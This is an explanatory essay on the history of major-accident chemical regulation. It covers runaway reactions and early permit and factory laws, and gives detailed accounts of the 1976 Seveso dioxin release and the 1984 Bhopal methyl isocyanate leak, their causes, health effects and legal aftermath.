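# Seveso, Bhopal and the Rise of Major-Accident Chemical Regulation

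## What is a major-accident hazard, and what did the law cover before the 1970s?

Chemical plants make, store and use substances that can burn, explode or poison. A major accident is a large release, fire or explosion caused by an industrial process running out of control that seriously endangers people or the environment, on or off the site. Two such accidents shaped much of the modern law. On 10 July 1976, a reactor at a chemical works near Seveso, a town north of Milan, released dioxin, a highly toxic by-product, over the surrounding towns. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a volatile and toxic pesticide ingredient, killing thousands of people. Europe's directives on major-accident hazards took their name from Seveso, and Bhopal led India, the United States and international bodies to make new law.

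The definition above follows the first of those directives, from 1982. *A Legal Framework on Dangerous Substances* (Pozzo, 2010) quotes its wording, which covers both "immediate or delayed" danger to people. A poison such as dioxin can injure people long after the cloud has gone, so a first-day count of the dead and injured would miss much of the harm.

### Hazard, risk and everyday injury

A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk also takes into account how likely that harm is. A tank of liquefied petroleum gas is a hazard wherever it stands, because a fire beneath it can burst the tank and turn the contents into a fireball. The risk depends on the state of the valves, how often they are inspected, and who lives within reach of the heat. In *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards* (December 1984), Barrell, an official of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), remarked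 that no one would want a hospital or a school within the fireball's radius, however remote the chance of the tank bursting, which is a judgement about hazard rather than risk. HSE had at first advised local councils to keep a blanket distance around dangerous sites and was moving towards advice that took probability into account, but Barrell doubted that its advice could ever leave out pure hazard.

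Most harm in industry does not come from accidents on this scale. In Britain around 1970, about 1,000 people a year died at work and about half a million were injured. These figures come from the 1972 report of Lord Robens's government committee on safety and health at work, which Payne (2018) reproduces in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*. Falls and unguarded machines hurt people often enough for an inspector to count the cases, compare factories and see whether safety is improving. Yearly deaths in British factories fell from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s.

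Major accidents are too rare to manage by counting them in this way. If each of 1,000 plants has one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe in any year, the country should expect one about every ten years, and nearly every plant manager will retire without having seen one. A clean record also proves little, because a plant with that level of risk has a 99.8 per cent chance of getting through twenty years without a catastrophe, and a plant ten times as dangerous still has a 98 per cent chance. Process safety, the prevention of major accidents in chemical plants, therefore has to work from an analysis of what could happen, and a low rate of cuts and broken bones is poor evidence that a plant has done that analysis.

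### How a reaction runs away

Chemical firms use many reactions that give off heat, which the plant has to remove, usually by passing cold water through a jacket or coil. As the reacting mixture gets hotter, heat production increases exponentially, but cooling increases only roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the coolant. HSE's *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* gives the rule of thumb that heat production doubles with every 10 °C rise.

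In an invented example, a reactor's coolant is at 20 °C and removes one unit of heat for every degree by which the reactor is hotter than the coolant. At 100 °C, the reaction produces 50 units and the coolant can remove 80, so the operators have a comfortable margin. At 110 °C, the reaction produces 100 units and the coolant removes 90. At 130 °C, the figures are 400 and 110. Above about 108 °C, the reaction produces heat faster than the plant can remove it, so the temperature rises faster and faster in what is called a runaway reaction.

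How long the operators have is something engineers can estimate. IChemE's *Technical Process Safety Seminar*, training material from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives a formula for a reactor that has lost all its cooling:

time to maximum rate = cRT² / (qE)

Here c is the heat capacity of the mixture per gram, R is the gas constant, T is the starting temperature in kelvin, q is the heat each gram gives off per second at that temperature, and E is the activation energy, which determines how sharply the reaction rate rises with temperature. Starting 10 °C hotter roughly doubles q and barely changes T², so it cuts the time about in half. Before that time is up, the reactor passes a point after which even fully restored cooling cannot bring it back under control.

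Failed cooling is the most frequent cause, according to the European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which reviewed 90 accidents of this type. Others began with a wrong recipe or a stirrer that someone forgot to start. The first reaction need not be violent. If cooling stops while unreacted material is still in the vessel, that material keeps reacting and heats the contents, perhaps until they begin to decompose and release more heat. This can happen even where no one intends a reaction. According to HSE's storage guidance, contamination can set off a tank of reactive material, as it did at Bhopal.

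### What decides how far the harm reaches

During a runaway reaction, liquids boil, gases form and the pressure rises. A relief valve opens at a set pressure and closes when the pressure falls, while a bursting disc is a thin plate that breaks at a set pressure and stays open. Both protect the vessel by letting out some of its contents. If the contents are toxic or flammable, the outlet ought to lead to equipment that makes them harmless, since a valve that opens straight to the air protects the plant but may poison people nearby. A scrubber brings the gas into contact with a liquid that dissolves or neutralises it, and a flare burns the gas at the top of a stack.

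All of this equipment has a limited capacity, and designers have to size it for the worst event rather than for a small leak. In one accident in the European Commission's collection, operators at a resin plant loaded a reactor with 30 tonnes of a reactive ingredient instead of the 20 in the recipe. The reactor's safety valve was too small for the reaction that followed. The reactor burst, three people died, and heavy pieces of the plant landed up to a kilometre away.

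When the equipment fails, the outcome depends on the inventory, the quantity of a dangerous substance on the site at one time, because a plant cannot release more than it holds. *Major Accident Prevention Policy in the European Union* (Duffield, 2003) explains that European law assumes the danger grows with the quantity present and puts heavier duties on sites above a higher threshold. The thresholds are rough. Barrell conceded that 24 tonnes of butane and 26 tonnes, stored in the same way on the same site, hardly differ in hazard or risk, although a threshold between them may decide which rules apply.

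The harm an accident does also depends on how close people are to it. When a fireworks store blew up in a mainly residential district of the Dutch city of Enschede in 2000, the blast destroyed the buildings within 200 metres and did major structural damage out to 750 metres. The explosion at Flixborough in England in 1974 killed 28 people at a plant in a thinly populated area. The official inquiry called the siting fortunate, and a speaker in the House of Commons quoted its opinion that a densely populated area would have meant death and serious injury on a much greater scale (Hansard, 1975).

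### Permits, fumes and factory rules

By the 1970s, governments had regulated chemical works for a century and a half. In France, a decree of 1810 required a permit for any works that gave off unhealthy or unpleasant smells. It sorted these works into three classes and required the first class to stand away from houses, but did not say how far. Le Roux (2009), in *La mise à distance de l'insalubrité et du risque industriel en ville*, recounts that a bill of 1799 would have kept gunpowder works, foundries and glassworks at least 30 metres from any dwelling, but Bonaparte's coup ended it. The chemists whom the government consulted in 1809 thought a general distance almost impossible to set, because sites, winds and gases differed so much. Their objection was fair, but it left the decision to local officials, who allowed even first-class works inside Paris if the plot was large enough.

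The permit also protected the manufacturer. Jean-Antoine Chaptal, one of the chemists behind the decree, owned chemical works and had complained that no one would invest while a police magistrate could close a factory at will. According to *Payer pour polluer* (Fressoz, 2013), the state authorised a factory, guaranteed its survival and sent aggrieved neighbours to the civil courts for compensation. The courts awarded compensation for scorched crops and for the cost of protective works, but not for possible future damage or the higher fire-insurance premiums that resulted from living near a dangerous factory.

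French officials could foresee a major accident, as a case from 1936 shows. A fertiliser works at Villeurbanne, next to Lyon, applied to make bleach using chlorine. The labour inspector, whose service had by then taken over the permits, wanted the windows shut and small chimneys to carry stray gas above the roof. Albert Morel, a chemistry professor who had earlier held the inspector's post and now sat on the departmental health council, asked what would happen if a worker's mistake or a faulty container let the chlorine out. Because the gas is heavier than air, it would roll in a wave towards a garden less than 100 metres away where women brought small children. Morel also presented maps showing schools 300 and 700 metres away. He opposed the permit and suggested that the firm move out of town.

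According to *Des usines à la campagne aux villes industrielles* (Bonnaud and Martinais, 2005), no institution took up this way of thinking. Labour inspectors looked after the people inside the factory. The first article of a 1958 permit for a Rhône-Poulenc group chemical site required staff to wear shoes with rubber or rope soles, and the permit then covered the conference room and the restaurant. Officials did not revise permits after issuing them, even when these were thirty or forty years old and the plant had changed greatly.

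Early British law on chemical works dealt with fumes. Alkali works, which made soda for industry, released hydrogen chloride, an acid gas that damaged the surrounding countryside. The Alkali Act of 1863 required them to condense at least 95 per cent of the gas, and an inspector with four assistants enforced the rule, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *Robert Angus Smith and the pressure for wider and tighter pollution regulation*. The percentage proved hard to measure. From 1874, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*, the law instead limited the acid in each cubic foot of escaping air to one-fifth of a grain, about 0.013 grams. This limit was exact and enforceable, but it covered only routine emissions, so a works could comply with it and still contain a vessel that might burst.

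Other dangers fell under separate laws. *Reflections on Robens* (Myers, 2022) lists those that the Robens committee wanted to merge, which covered factories, mines, agriculture, explosives, petroleum, nuclear installations and alkali works. The factory acts protected employees through detailed rules, and inspectors checked compliance. In 1970 they made some 300,000 visits, which led to prosecutions for fewer than 3,000 offences, and the average fine under the Factories Act was £40. Explosives law came closest to the modern approach, because it tied the quantity that a licensed site could hold to its distance from other buildings. Petroleum also needed a licence, but the licensing authority for a very large installation could be a small local council. The Robens committee wanted to hand such sites to the central inspectorate.

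### The gap, and why it grew

The chemical industry was therefore regulated, but in most countries no one had to work out the worst accident that a plant could cause. Operators did not have to prove to an authority that the danger was under control, and neighbours had no right to be told about it. The 1982 directive introduced all of these duties at European level, as Pozzo describes. The older law looks thin by comparison, but it was written to solve different problems. The social reformer Sidney Webb wrote in 1910, in a passage that the Robens committee quoted, that each British factory statute "aimed at remedying a single ascertained evil". Laws made in this way dealt with known harms such as acid fumes and unguarded machines, but not with accidents that were still conjecture, such as a cloud of chlorine over a children's garden.

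While plants were small, the omission did relatively little harm. After 1945 firms built larger plants to reduce the cost per tonne, and chemical inventories grew with them, often close to housing. Barrell dates the first British warning about the danger to the public to the chief factory inspector's report for 1967. The Robens committee found that industry was storing and using explosive and flammable materials on a scale "undreamed of even a decade ago". Larger vessels also made runaway reactions harder to control. A vessel twice as wide and twice as tall holds eight times as much reacting liquid but has only four times the wall area through which to cool it. Designers can compensate with coils and external coolers if they know how much heat to expect. The European Commission's bulletin lists increases in scale among the factors in past runaways.

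Early in the twentieth century, chemical firms moved south of Lyon to get away from neighbours. Bonnaud and Martinais trace how petrochemical plants and working-class districts there spread towards each other from the 1950s and met by the end of the 1960s. Planning law was slow to take effect, and the labour inspectors had other priorities. The 1810 decree had in any case barred anyone who built beside an authorised first-class works from demanding its removal.

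The British government did not know where all the country's largest hazards were. In April 1975, ten months after Flixborough, a member of Parliament asked how many major-hazard sites the country had and how many of them were large stores of liquefied petroleum gas. The minister replied that no precise total existed for the gas stores, because some had never come under any of the laws inspectors enforced (Hansard, 1975).

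## What happened at Seveso in July 1976?

Italian officials knew little about the chemical plant in Meda, the town next to Seveso. Its operator, ICMESA, belonged to the Swiss firm Givaudan, a subsidiary of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. ICMESA had told the town that the plant made pharmaceuticals, and it did not notify the mayor when it began making 2,4,5-trichlorophenol (TCP), an ingredient of the disinfectant hexachlorophene. By 1976 it was making TCP without a valid fire-safety certificate, because the fire service would not renew the old one until ICMESA described its process and materials. Lagadec's *Le risque technologique majeur* recounts the Italian parliamentary inquiry that established these facts.

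### The process and ICMESA's changes to it

Operators made TCP by heating tetrachlorobenzene with caustic soda in a solvent to produce the sodium salt of TCP, then adding acid. In a side reaction, two molecules of the salt can join to form 2,3,7,8-tetrachlorodibenzo-p-dioxin (TCDD), usually called dioxin. Only traces form below about 200 °C, but a runaway reaction produces far more. *Seveso* (Hailwood, 2016) reports that ICMESA protected against TCDD by carefully controlling the temperature.

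Each batch went into a 10,000-litre reactor. *How the Study of Accident Case Histories Can Prevent Runaway Reaction Accidents* (Gustin, 2001) lists the load as 2,000 kg of tetrachlorobenzene, 1,000 kg of caustic soda, 3,235 kg of ethylene glycol as the main solvent and 603 kg of xylene to help remove water. Operators heated the mixture to about 170 °C, distilled off the xylene and then the glycol, and stopped the reaction with a large amount of cold water.

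ICMESA changed the process described in Givaudan's patent. For each mole of tetrachlorobenzene, the patent specified two moles of caustic soda and 11.5 of glycol, while ICMESA used three and 5.5. Hailwood gives the same change as a rise in caustic soda concentration from 17.5 to 31.6 per cent. The patent also called for adding acid to neutralise the caustic soda before distillation, but ICMESA distilled first. Caustic soda and glycol can react and give off heat, and ICMESA's changes kept more caustic soda in hot contact with less glycol for longer. Less glycol also meant less liquid to absorb heat, and distillation reduced the amount further. The inquiry concluded that the changes lowered costs and made both TCDD formation and a runaway reaction more likely.

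### The last batch

The batch began at 4 pm on Friday 9 July, ten hours late. The inquiry pointed out that managers knew how long each step took and so could tell what state the batch would be in when the shift ended on Saturday morning. By then the operators had removed the xylene but only 500 kg of the glycol, about 15 per cent. The written procedure allowed them to stop before removing any solvent, or after removing all of it and adding the water, but they stopped partway through the removal. They shut off the steam, switched off the stirrer about 15 minutes later and left the reactor at 158 °C with no active cooling. Gustin puts the shutdown at 5 am and Hailwood at 6 am.

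At 12:37 pm the bursting disc opened, at 3.5 bar according to HSE's *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, or 3.8 bar according to Hailwood. The disc was meant to protect the vessel early in the process and while compressed gas pushed liquid from one vessel to another, and it was not sized for a runaway reaction. HSE notes that a disc with a lower setting would have opened sooner, at a less dangerous temperature. The disc's manufacturer had recommended a second vessel to catch toxic material, but ICMESA had not fitted one, so the contents escaped through a roof vent. The release lasted about 20 minutes, and the cloud drifted south-east over the houses.

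The reactor had no automatic alarm or shutdown. A foreman who happened to be near the plant intervened, and the inquiry concluded that this lucky intervention prevented a worse outcome.

### What set off the runaway?

In laboratory tests, the violent decomposition began at 220 °C or above, about 60 degrees hotter than the abandoned batch. Givaudan argued that its heating system could not heat the reactor above 190 °C and that it therefore had no reason to install an alarm.

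Hailwood describes an answer that T. G. Theofanous proposed in 1981. The steam in the heating coil was superheated, meaning hotter than the boiling point of water at that pressure, and the batch filled only about a third of the reactor. The bare wall above the liquid had therefore reached about 300 °C. The stirrer mixed any hot liquid at the surface into the rest, but once it stopped, heat radiating from the wall could warm a thin top layer to 220–230 °C. Experiments indicated that this was hot enough to start the reaction.

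Gustin thinks the mixture needed no outside heat. Caustic soda and glycol form a compound called sodium glycoxide, whose decomposition speeds itself up even at a constant temperature. A test that warms a sample steadily can miss such a reaction, because the sample spends too little time at each temperature. In those tests, heat from the decomposition appeared at 230–250 °C, but in samples held at a constant temperature it appeared at 190 °C after a long wait. Gustin infers that the decomposition may have been under way in the reactor at 160 or 170 °C.

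That last step is an extrapolation. If heat production doubles every 10 °C, as a rule of thumb, the reaction would run about nine times slower at 158 °C than at 190 °C. But a large unstirred vessel loses little heat, and this one stood for about seven hours. Theofanous's account depends on the state of the steam and the wall, and Gustin complains that published descriptions disagree even about the temperature of the batch and whether the steam valve leaked. Both mechanisms could also have been at work, with a hot surface layer speeding up a decomposition that had already begun. Which explanation is right matters for other plants, because on Gustin's account cooler steam would not have made it safe to leave this mixture hot over a weekend. On either account, the firm could have avoided the accident by following its own procedure.

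### Sixteen days to the first evacuation

Readers can follow the warnings almost day by day using the chronology in United Nations University's *A moral paradox* and Lagadec's account of the inquiry.

| Date in 1976 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | A foreman telephones the deputy head of production at about 1 pm. Word reaches the carabinieri, the military police, at 8 pm. | Hailwood |
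| 11 July | Givaudan's technical director suspects dioxin by 2.15 pm. Later that afternoon ICMESA managers give the mayors of Seveso and Meda their first warning, about local fruit and vegetables, and tell the carabinieri of a cloud of herbicide. | Lagadec, Hailwood |
| 12 July | The factory reopens. ICMESA writes to the health officer that it cannot assess the substances in the cloud. | Lagadec |
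| 14 July | Givaudan's laboratory in Switzerland finds TCDD. | Lagadec |
| 15 July | Company managers meet the mayors and do not mention dioxin. The mayor of Seveso declares about 12 hectares contaminated. | Lagadec, United Nations University |
| 19 July | Givaudan tells the local authorities that it has found TCDD. | United Nations University |
| 20 July | Givaudan makes a public statement in Geneva. | United Nations University |
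| 23 July | The provincial health council sees no need for further measures. | Lagadec |
| 26 July | The authorities and the army evacuate the first 225 people. | United Nations University |

The laboratory had no result for the first four of the sixteen days. For the next five, the company knew about the TCDD and did not tell the authorities. Roche later claimed that ICMESA's technical director had announced it on 17 July, which would shorten this period to three days. Officials were mainly responsible for the last seven days of delay. Roche's director of clinical research, Giuseppe Reggiani, consulted other firms that had experienced dioxin accidents, and they recommended evacuation. When Reggiani called for drastic measures on 23 July, the head of the regional health department accused him of bluffing.

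Some officials also held information back. The local health officer went to Zurich to find out whether dioxin was involved and confirmed to the mayor of Seveso on 20 July that it was, but decided not to release the news at a meeting that evening. On the fiftieth anniversary in July 2026, Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, spoke of very grave reticence and concealment (il Giornale, *Disastro di Seveso, 50 anni fa la fuoriuscita di diossina*, 2026).

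Hailwood counts 208 people from 37 houses in the first evacuation, though accounts differ slightly. By 29 July the evacuation had grown to cover 108 hectares and about 730 people.

### The contamination zones

The authorities divided the land according to the amount of TCDD in the soil. The levels and resident numbers below come from Hailwood, and the areas from the United Nations University chronology.

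| Zone | TCDD in soil (micrograms per square metre) | Area (hectares) | Residents | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | More than 50 | 108 | 736 | Evacuation |
| B | 5–50 | About 270 | 4,700 | No evacuation; children under 12 and women in early pregnancy to leave during the day |
| R | Less than 5 | 1,400 | 31,800 | Restrictions on local produce and farming |

These boundaries were partly political. A NATO scientific report had proposed a limit of 0.0125 micrograms per square metre, which was 400 times stricter than the 5 micrograms the region adopted and too low for the available instruments to measure. Laura Conti, a doctor and Communist member of the regional council, voted for the looser limit. She later explained that no safe dose was known, but that a much stricter limit would have meant moving about 12,000 people, perhaps into tents, to avoid a harm that was only probable.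 Lagadec writes that the boundaries tended to follow municipal borders, roads and railways, which helped convince residents that the danger was invented. On 10 October, evacuated families drove through the barbed wire and reoccupied their homes for several hours.

In late 1977, 511 evacuees returned to the less contaminated parts of zone A. The authorities demolished the worst-affected houses, and most of the zone is now a park, the Bosco delle Querce. Radman (2026), in *Nel cuore della tragedia di Seveso, che compie 50 anni, ora c’è*, describes excavation for a new motorway whose route runs beside and partly through the park.

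### How much dioxin escaped

Nobody could measure the dioxin release directly, and early estimates ranged from 500 grams to 130 kg. According to the United Nations University chronology, the generally accepted figure by 1993 was 200–300 grams, although some experts had suggested 40 kg or more. Gustin gives about 2 kg. Later medical reviews give much higher figures. *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer* puts the release at 15–30 kg, and *Risk for animal and human health related to the presence of dioxins* puts it at up to 30 kg.

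Multiplying area by soil level suggests why the figures are so far apart. It gives at most about 200 grams for zones B and R together. Zone A held at least 54 grams, and would have held about 5 kg if all of it had matched the 5,000 micrograms per square metre reported for the worst ground. A total of a few hundred grams in the soil is therefore believable, but 15 kg is not.

The reactor's contents suggest a larger release. Gustin gives the TCDD concentration in the released material as 3,500 parts per million and writes that the whole batch escaped. The batch weighed roughly 5.6 tonnes after distillation, so at that concentration it contained about 20 kg of TCDD, ten times Gustin's own total. The low estimates are probably based on what people found on the ground, and the high ones on what the reactor could have produced. Some of the difference may be TCDD that stayed in the plant, blew further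 away or broke down in sunlight.

### Illness, animals and pregnancies

No one died immediately, and HSE records no human deaths attributed to TCDD. Within a day, about twenty children had sores, burn-like marks and fever. About 3,300 animals died, and the authorities slaughtered many more to keep TCDD out of the food chain, for a total of 81,000.

The clearest injury was chloracne, a severe and persistent acne that dioxin causes. An international committee confirmed the official count of 193 cases in 1984. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* rounds this to about 200 children and describes a spontaneous recovery, whereas the United Nations University account mentions cases that took years to clear and left permanent scars. Popular accounts sometimes give as many as 640 cases without defining a case. These counts may include the early skin injuries, some of which were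 probably burns from caustic soda in the cloud, since chloracne appeared only weeks later.

HSE counts 26 abortions among exposed women. Italian law then allowed abortion only in special cases. Because no one had proved that dioxin harmed a pregnant woman's physical health, women had to show that continuing the pregnancy endangered their mental health. Some hospitals turned women away. The number therefore reflects fear and access to doctors, and does not measure damage to the foetus.

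Birth defects were harder still to assess. The authorities recorded 4 in 1976 and 38 in 1977, while a local citizens' committee counted 34 and 122. One expert report put the 1977 rate at 1.36 per cent of births, ten times the previous year's 0.13 per cent but below the 2.5–3 per cent usual in Western countries. The 1976 rate was implausibly low, so better recording could explain much of the rise, but without a reliable figure from before the accident, a real increase cannot be ruled out. Critics also objected that the official studies covered eleven municipalities with 220,000 people, which would dilute any effect in the small contaminated area.

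### Cancer and the long follow-up

Epidemiologists have compared residents of the three zones with people from the uncontaminated land around them ever since. Consonni, Pesatori and colleagues followed deaths up to 2001 among 278,108 people who lived in the area in 1976, or who moved there or were born there in the next ten years (*Mortality in a population exposed to dioxin after the Seveso, Italy, accident*, 2008). Zone A had 42 cancer deaths against an expected 40.8, according to the review *TCDD and cancer*. Three were from non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, against 0.9 expected.

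The total is only partly reassuring. With about 41 deaths expected, chance alone can easily move the count by a dozen either way, so the study could have missed an increase of a quarter. The lymphoma result is based on three people. Pesatori, Consonni and colleagues (2009), in *Cancer incidence in the population exposed to dioxin after the "Seveso accident"*, looked at new cancers from 1977 to 1996 instead of deaths. They also found no overall excess of cancer in any zone, but found more cancers of the blood and lymphatic system, and more breast cancer in zone A. Consonni, Rognoni and colleagues have since extended the follow-up of both deaths and new cancers to 2013.

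A person's address is only a rough guide to their dose, because TCDD levels varied widely within each zone. Median TCDD in blood was 447 parts per trillion in zone A, 94 in zone B and 48 in zone R, compared with a normal level of about 10. Doctors had frozen blood samples soon after the accident, and by 1988 laboratories could measure TCDD in the small amounts that remained. The Seveso Women's Health Study used such samples from 981 women who were 40 or younger and living in zones A and B at the time of the accident. *Dioxin Exposure and Cancer Risk in the Seveso Women's Health Study* (Warner, Mocarelli and colleagues, 2011) found that the cancer rate rose with the level of TCDD in a woman's blood. This is better evidence of a link than the comparison of zones, though the cohort is small.

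Other findings are mixed. Women exposed before puberty had menstrual cycles about a day longer, and exposed women had fewer fibroids (benign growths in the womb). Men with more TCDD in their blood fathered a lower proportion of boys. Researchers have also followed 677 children born to the women after the accident, who were aged 2 to 38 when they took part.

### Compensation and prosecutions

Roche promised on 11 August 1976 to pay for the damage. ICMESA made its first payments to individuals in February 1977 and settled most private claims out of court. It later paid 15 billion lire to the town of Seveso and 5.6 billion in total to Meda, Desio and Cesano Maderno. The Italian government had meanwhile lent the region 40 billion lire for emergency measures, a sum it raised to 115 billion in 1978.

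Prosecutors charged five people. In 1985 the Milan appeal court upheld the convictions of two of them, the director of ICMESA and the technical director of Givaudan. Left-wing terrorists had killed ICMESA's former head of production in 1980.

*A moral paradox* attributes much of Seveso's recovery to the quick acceptance of blame. It suggests that earlier regulation might have made the aftermath worse, because a firm that had complied with every safety rule could have used its compliance to contest the claims. This is conjecture, as the paper acknowledges, and it assumes that the accident would have happened anyway. The settlements did not reach everyone, and the courts at first excluded residents who had suffered distress and restrictions but no material loss. In 1991 a Milan civil court accepted that exposure and its disruption of daily life were themselves grounds for damages, and awarded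 2 million lire each to 21 residents of zones B and R. Two years later another 850 people began proceedings against Givaudan.

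## What happened at Bhopal in December 1984?

The poison at Bhopal was methyl isocyanate (MIC), an ingredient that the operator kept in tanks by the tens of tonnes, whereas the poison at Seveso was a trace by-product. Union Carbide India Limited, majority-owned by the American firm Union Carbide Corporation, reacted MIC with alpha-naphthol to make the insecticide carbaryl. MIC boils at 39 °C, its vapour is twice as dense as air, and it reacts violently with water.

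### Why the plant held so much MIC

A manufacturer can make carbaryl without MIC by reacting alpha-naphthol with phosgene, a poison gas, and then adding methylamine. *Bhopal* (Ayres and Rohatgi, 1987) says the industry rejected this route because it meant storing phosgene. *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (French Ministry for Sustainable Development, 2014) adds that the route costs more. Cost is the better explanation at Bhopal, since the plant already made phosgene to produce MIC and had a tank for it.

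The plant at first imported its MIC in steel drums. From 1980 it made its own and stored it in three underground tanks of 57 cubic metres each. The design included some storage because pesticide production ran partly in batches, but according to JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine, it called for keeping the stock to a minimum. Gustin points out that a continuous MIC unit suits steady, heavy use, and that when demand is occasional, operators can only run the unit now and then to fill the tanks.

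Demand fell sharply after 1981, and by 1984 the plant was running at barely half its capacity. The company decided to close it by 31 December 1984 and to use up the remaining raw materials first. A last production run, from 18 to 22 October, filled tank 610. *UCC's Report* quotes Union Carbide's own investigation, which put the total stock after that run at 183,000 pounds (83 tonnes). The pesticide unit could use at most three tonnes a day, so this was about four weeks' supply.

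Operators meant to turn all the methyl isocyanate (MIC) into pesticide, but the assassination of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi on 31 October led to unrest and a curfew that interrupted work until the end of November. On 30 November and 1 December they tried to push the MIC out of tank 610 with nitrogen gas, but the tank would not hold pressure and the MIC stayed in it (Loss Prevention Bulletin, *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on*, 2024).

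### The reaction in tank 610

On the evening of 2 December the tank held about 41 tonnes of MIC and was at least 70 per cent full, although the operating rules set a limit of half. Between 500 and 1,000 kg of water got in, an amount that investigators worked out from experiments and from the residue. Water and MIC react to form methylamine and carbon dioxide:

CH₃NCO + H₂O → CH₃NH₂ + CO₂

The methylamine then combines with more MIC to form dimethylurea. Both steps give off heat, and the carbon dioxide raises the pressure. Together, the two reactions use up only about six tonnes of MIC per tonne of water, so most of the MIC never reacted with water. The heat boiled much of it and caused some of the rest to react with itself, which released more heat and formed a solid called MIC trimer.

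Operators had run the October distillation too hot, which left 12 to 16 per cent chloroform in the last of the product instead of the permitted 0.5 per cent. According to the company's investigators, whose findings appear in Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), the chloroform broke down in the heat and corroded the stainless steel, which put iron into the mixture. Iron speeds up the formation of trimer.

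The control room operators had some warning. The tank's pressure was 0.14 bar above atmospheric at 10.20 pm and 0.7 bar at 11 pm, after a shift change. The new operator thought the second reading was normal, since it was within the permitted range and staff often raised the pressure on purpose to move MIC. Only someone who compared the two readings would have noticed that the pressure had risen fivefold in forty minutes. At about 11.30 pm workers' eyes began to sting. One of them reported a leak to the supervisor, who decided to deal with it after the tea break.

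Soon after midnight the pressure rose beyond the gauge's range. The relief valve opened at about 2.8 bar, and gas poured from a stack some 30 metres high for about two hours. The concrete over the tank cracked, but the tank did not burst.

The 2024 Loss Prevention Bulletin's estimate that 28–30 tonnes of gas escaped is more credible than the 40 tonnes in many accounts. Forty tonnes is nearly everything in the tank, but about 12.5 tonnes of residue remained. Gustin's figure of 36 tonnes is also hard to reconcile with that much residue. The exact composition of the gas remains unknown.

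### The safeguards

Managers shut down the cooling plant in June 1984, and the MIC warmed from about 0 °C to between 15 and 20 °C. Cold storage would have slowed the early reaction and given the operators more time, but it could not have stopped a runaway of this size. The 1985 Loss Prevention Bulletin rates the cooling plant at 30 tons of refrigeration, or about 105 kilowatts. Ayres and Rohatgi's figures imply that each kilogram of water released 8.6 megajoules, so the cooling plant would have needed 11 hours to remove the heat released by 500 kg of water, not counting the heat from trimer formation.

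Once the refrigeration was off, the tank was always warmer than the temperature alarm's setting. Staff disconnected the alarm instead of resetting it to a higher temperature. The tanks had no high-pressure alarm.

**Scrubber.** The scrubber ran on caustic soda, and Gustin gives its capacity as 4 tonnes of MIC in the first 30 minutes and less than 2 tonnes an hour after that, because it had no cooling. Over a two-hour release it could therefore have neutralised at most:

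4 tonnes + (1.5 hours × 2 tonnes per hour) = 7 tonnes

If 28 tonnes came out in that time, the average rate was 14 tonnes an hour, and a scrubber in perfect order would have let three-quarters of it through. At Gustin's own estimate of 10 tonnes an hour, 13 tonnes would still have escaped. Ayres and Rohatgi quote a higher scrubber rating of 8 tonnes an hour, which matches Gustin's figure for the first half-hour. Even if the scrubber had kept up that rate for two hours, 12 tonnes would have escaped. They also quote a rating of 86 kg an hour, which probably refers to routine venting.

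The scrubber had been on standby since 23 October, and when the supervisor started its pumps during the release, the meter showed no flow. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) reports that the caustic soda was warm the next morning, so it had neutralised some of the gas.

Maintenance staff had removed a corroded section of the pipe leading to the flare and not replaced it. Engineers disagree about whether a working flare would have helped. Macleod (2014), in *Impressions of Bhopal*, thinks it could have greatly reduced the harm or even prevented it. Ayres and Rohatgi think that lighting the flare would have caused a violent explosion, because it was designed only for small flows.

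Tank 619 was designed as a spare for emergencies. It held less than a tonne, but its faulty gauge showed it about 20 per cent full, and no one opened the valve to it. The tank could have taken some of the reacting liquid, although the reaction would have continued there.

Fire crews sprayed a curtain of water to knock down the gas, but the water reached only 12 to 15 metres, about half the height of the stack. Its designers had meant the curtain for spills on the ground.

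Working equipment would have reduced and delayed the release, perhaps long enough for the operators to intervene. None of it could have handled 41 tonnes of MIC in a full runaway reaction, because no one had designed it for that. Storing much less MIC in the tank would have made a bigger difference than any repair.

### How did the water get in?

Investigators for the company and for the Indian government agreed that water had set off the runaway reaction, but disagreed on how it had entered the tank. Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues (1985) wrote the official Indian study, *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas*. According to Macleod's summary of their account, workers were washing out a filter that evening and had not inserted a slip blind, a metal plate that seals off a pipe. Water backed up into a shared vent line, rose seven metres and ran about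 150 metres to tank 610.

There is good evidence for parts of this account. The worker who did the washing said the plate was missing, and the maintenance sheet did not call for one. A connecting pipe joined the two vent systems. The tank also failed to hold nitrogen, which suggests a leaking valve, and water could have come in where the nitrogen went out. But the water would have had to pass several valves that should have been shut, and the company's experts thought the hose pressure was too low. Two months later, investigators drilled into the vent line at its lowest point and found no water. Macleod replies that hot gas could have cleared the line, or the water could have leaked out at the joints.

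Union Carbide's first report, in March 1985, left open whether someone had added the water by accident or on purpose. Later that year the company suggested sabotage to a state inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*. Kalelkar (1988) gave the full theory in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, which was that a disgruntled employee intending to spoil the batch had removed a pressure gauge from the tank and attached a water hose in its place.

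The evidence for sabotage is a missing gauge, a hose left running, altered logs and reports of a commotion during the tea break. It is much stronger evidence that a hose was at the tank than that anyone had a motive. Everyone on the shift disputed the sabotage story. Kalelkar was also not a disinterested witness, since he had belonged to Union Carbide's own investigating team, according to CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power*. The company's legal defence was that no safety system can stop a deliberate act. However, the Indian authorities kept the company's investigators away from key witnesses, and the few interviews they managed took place more than a year later, when memories were less reliable.

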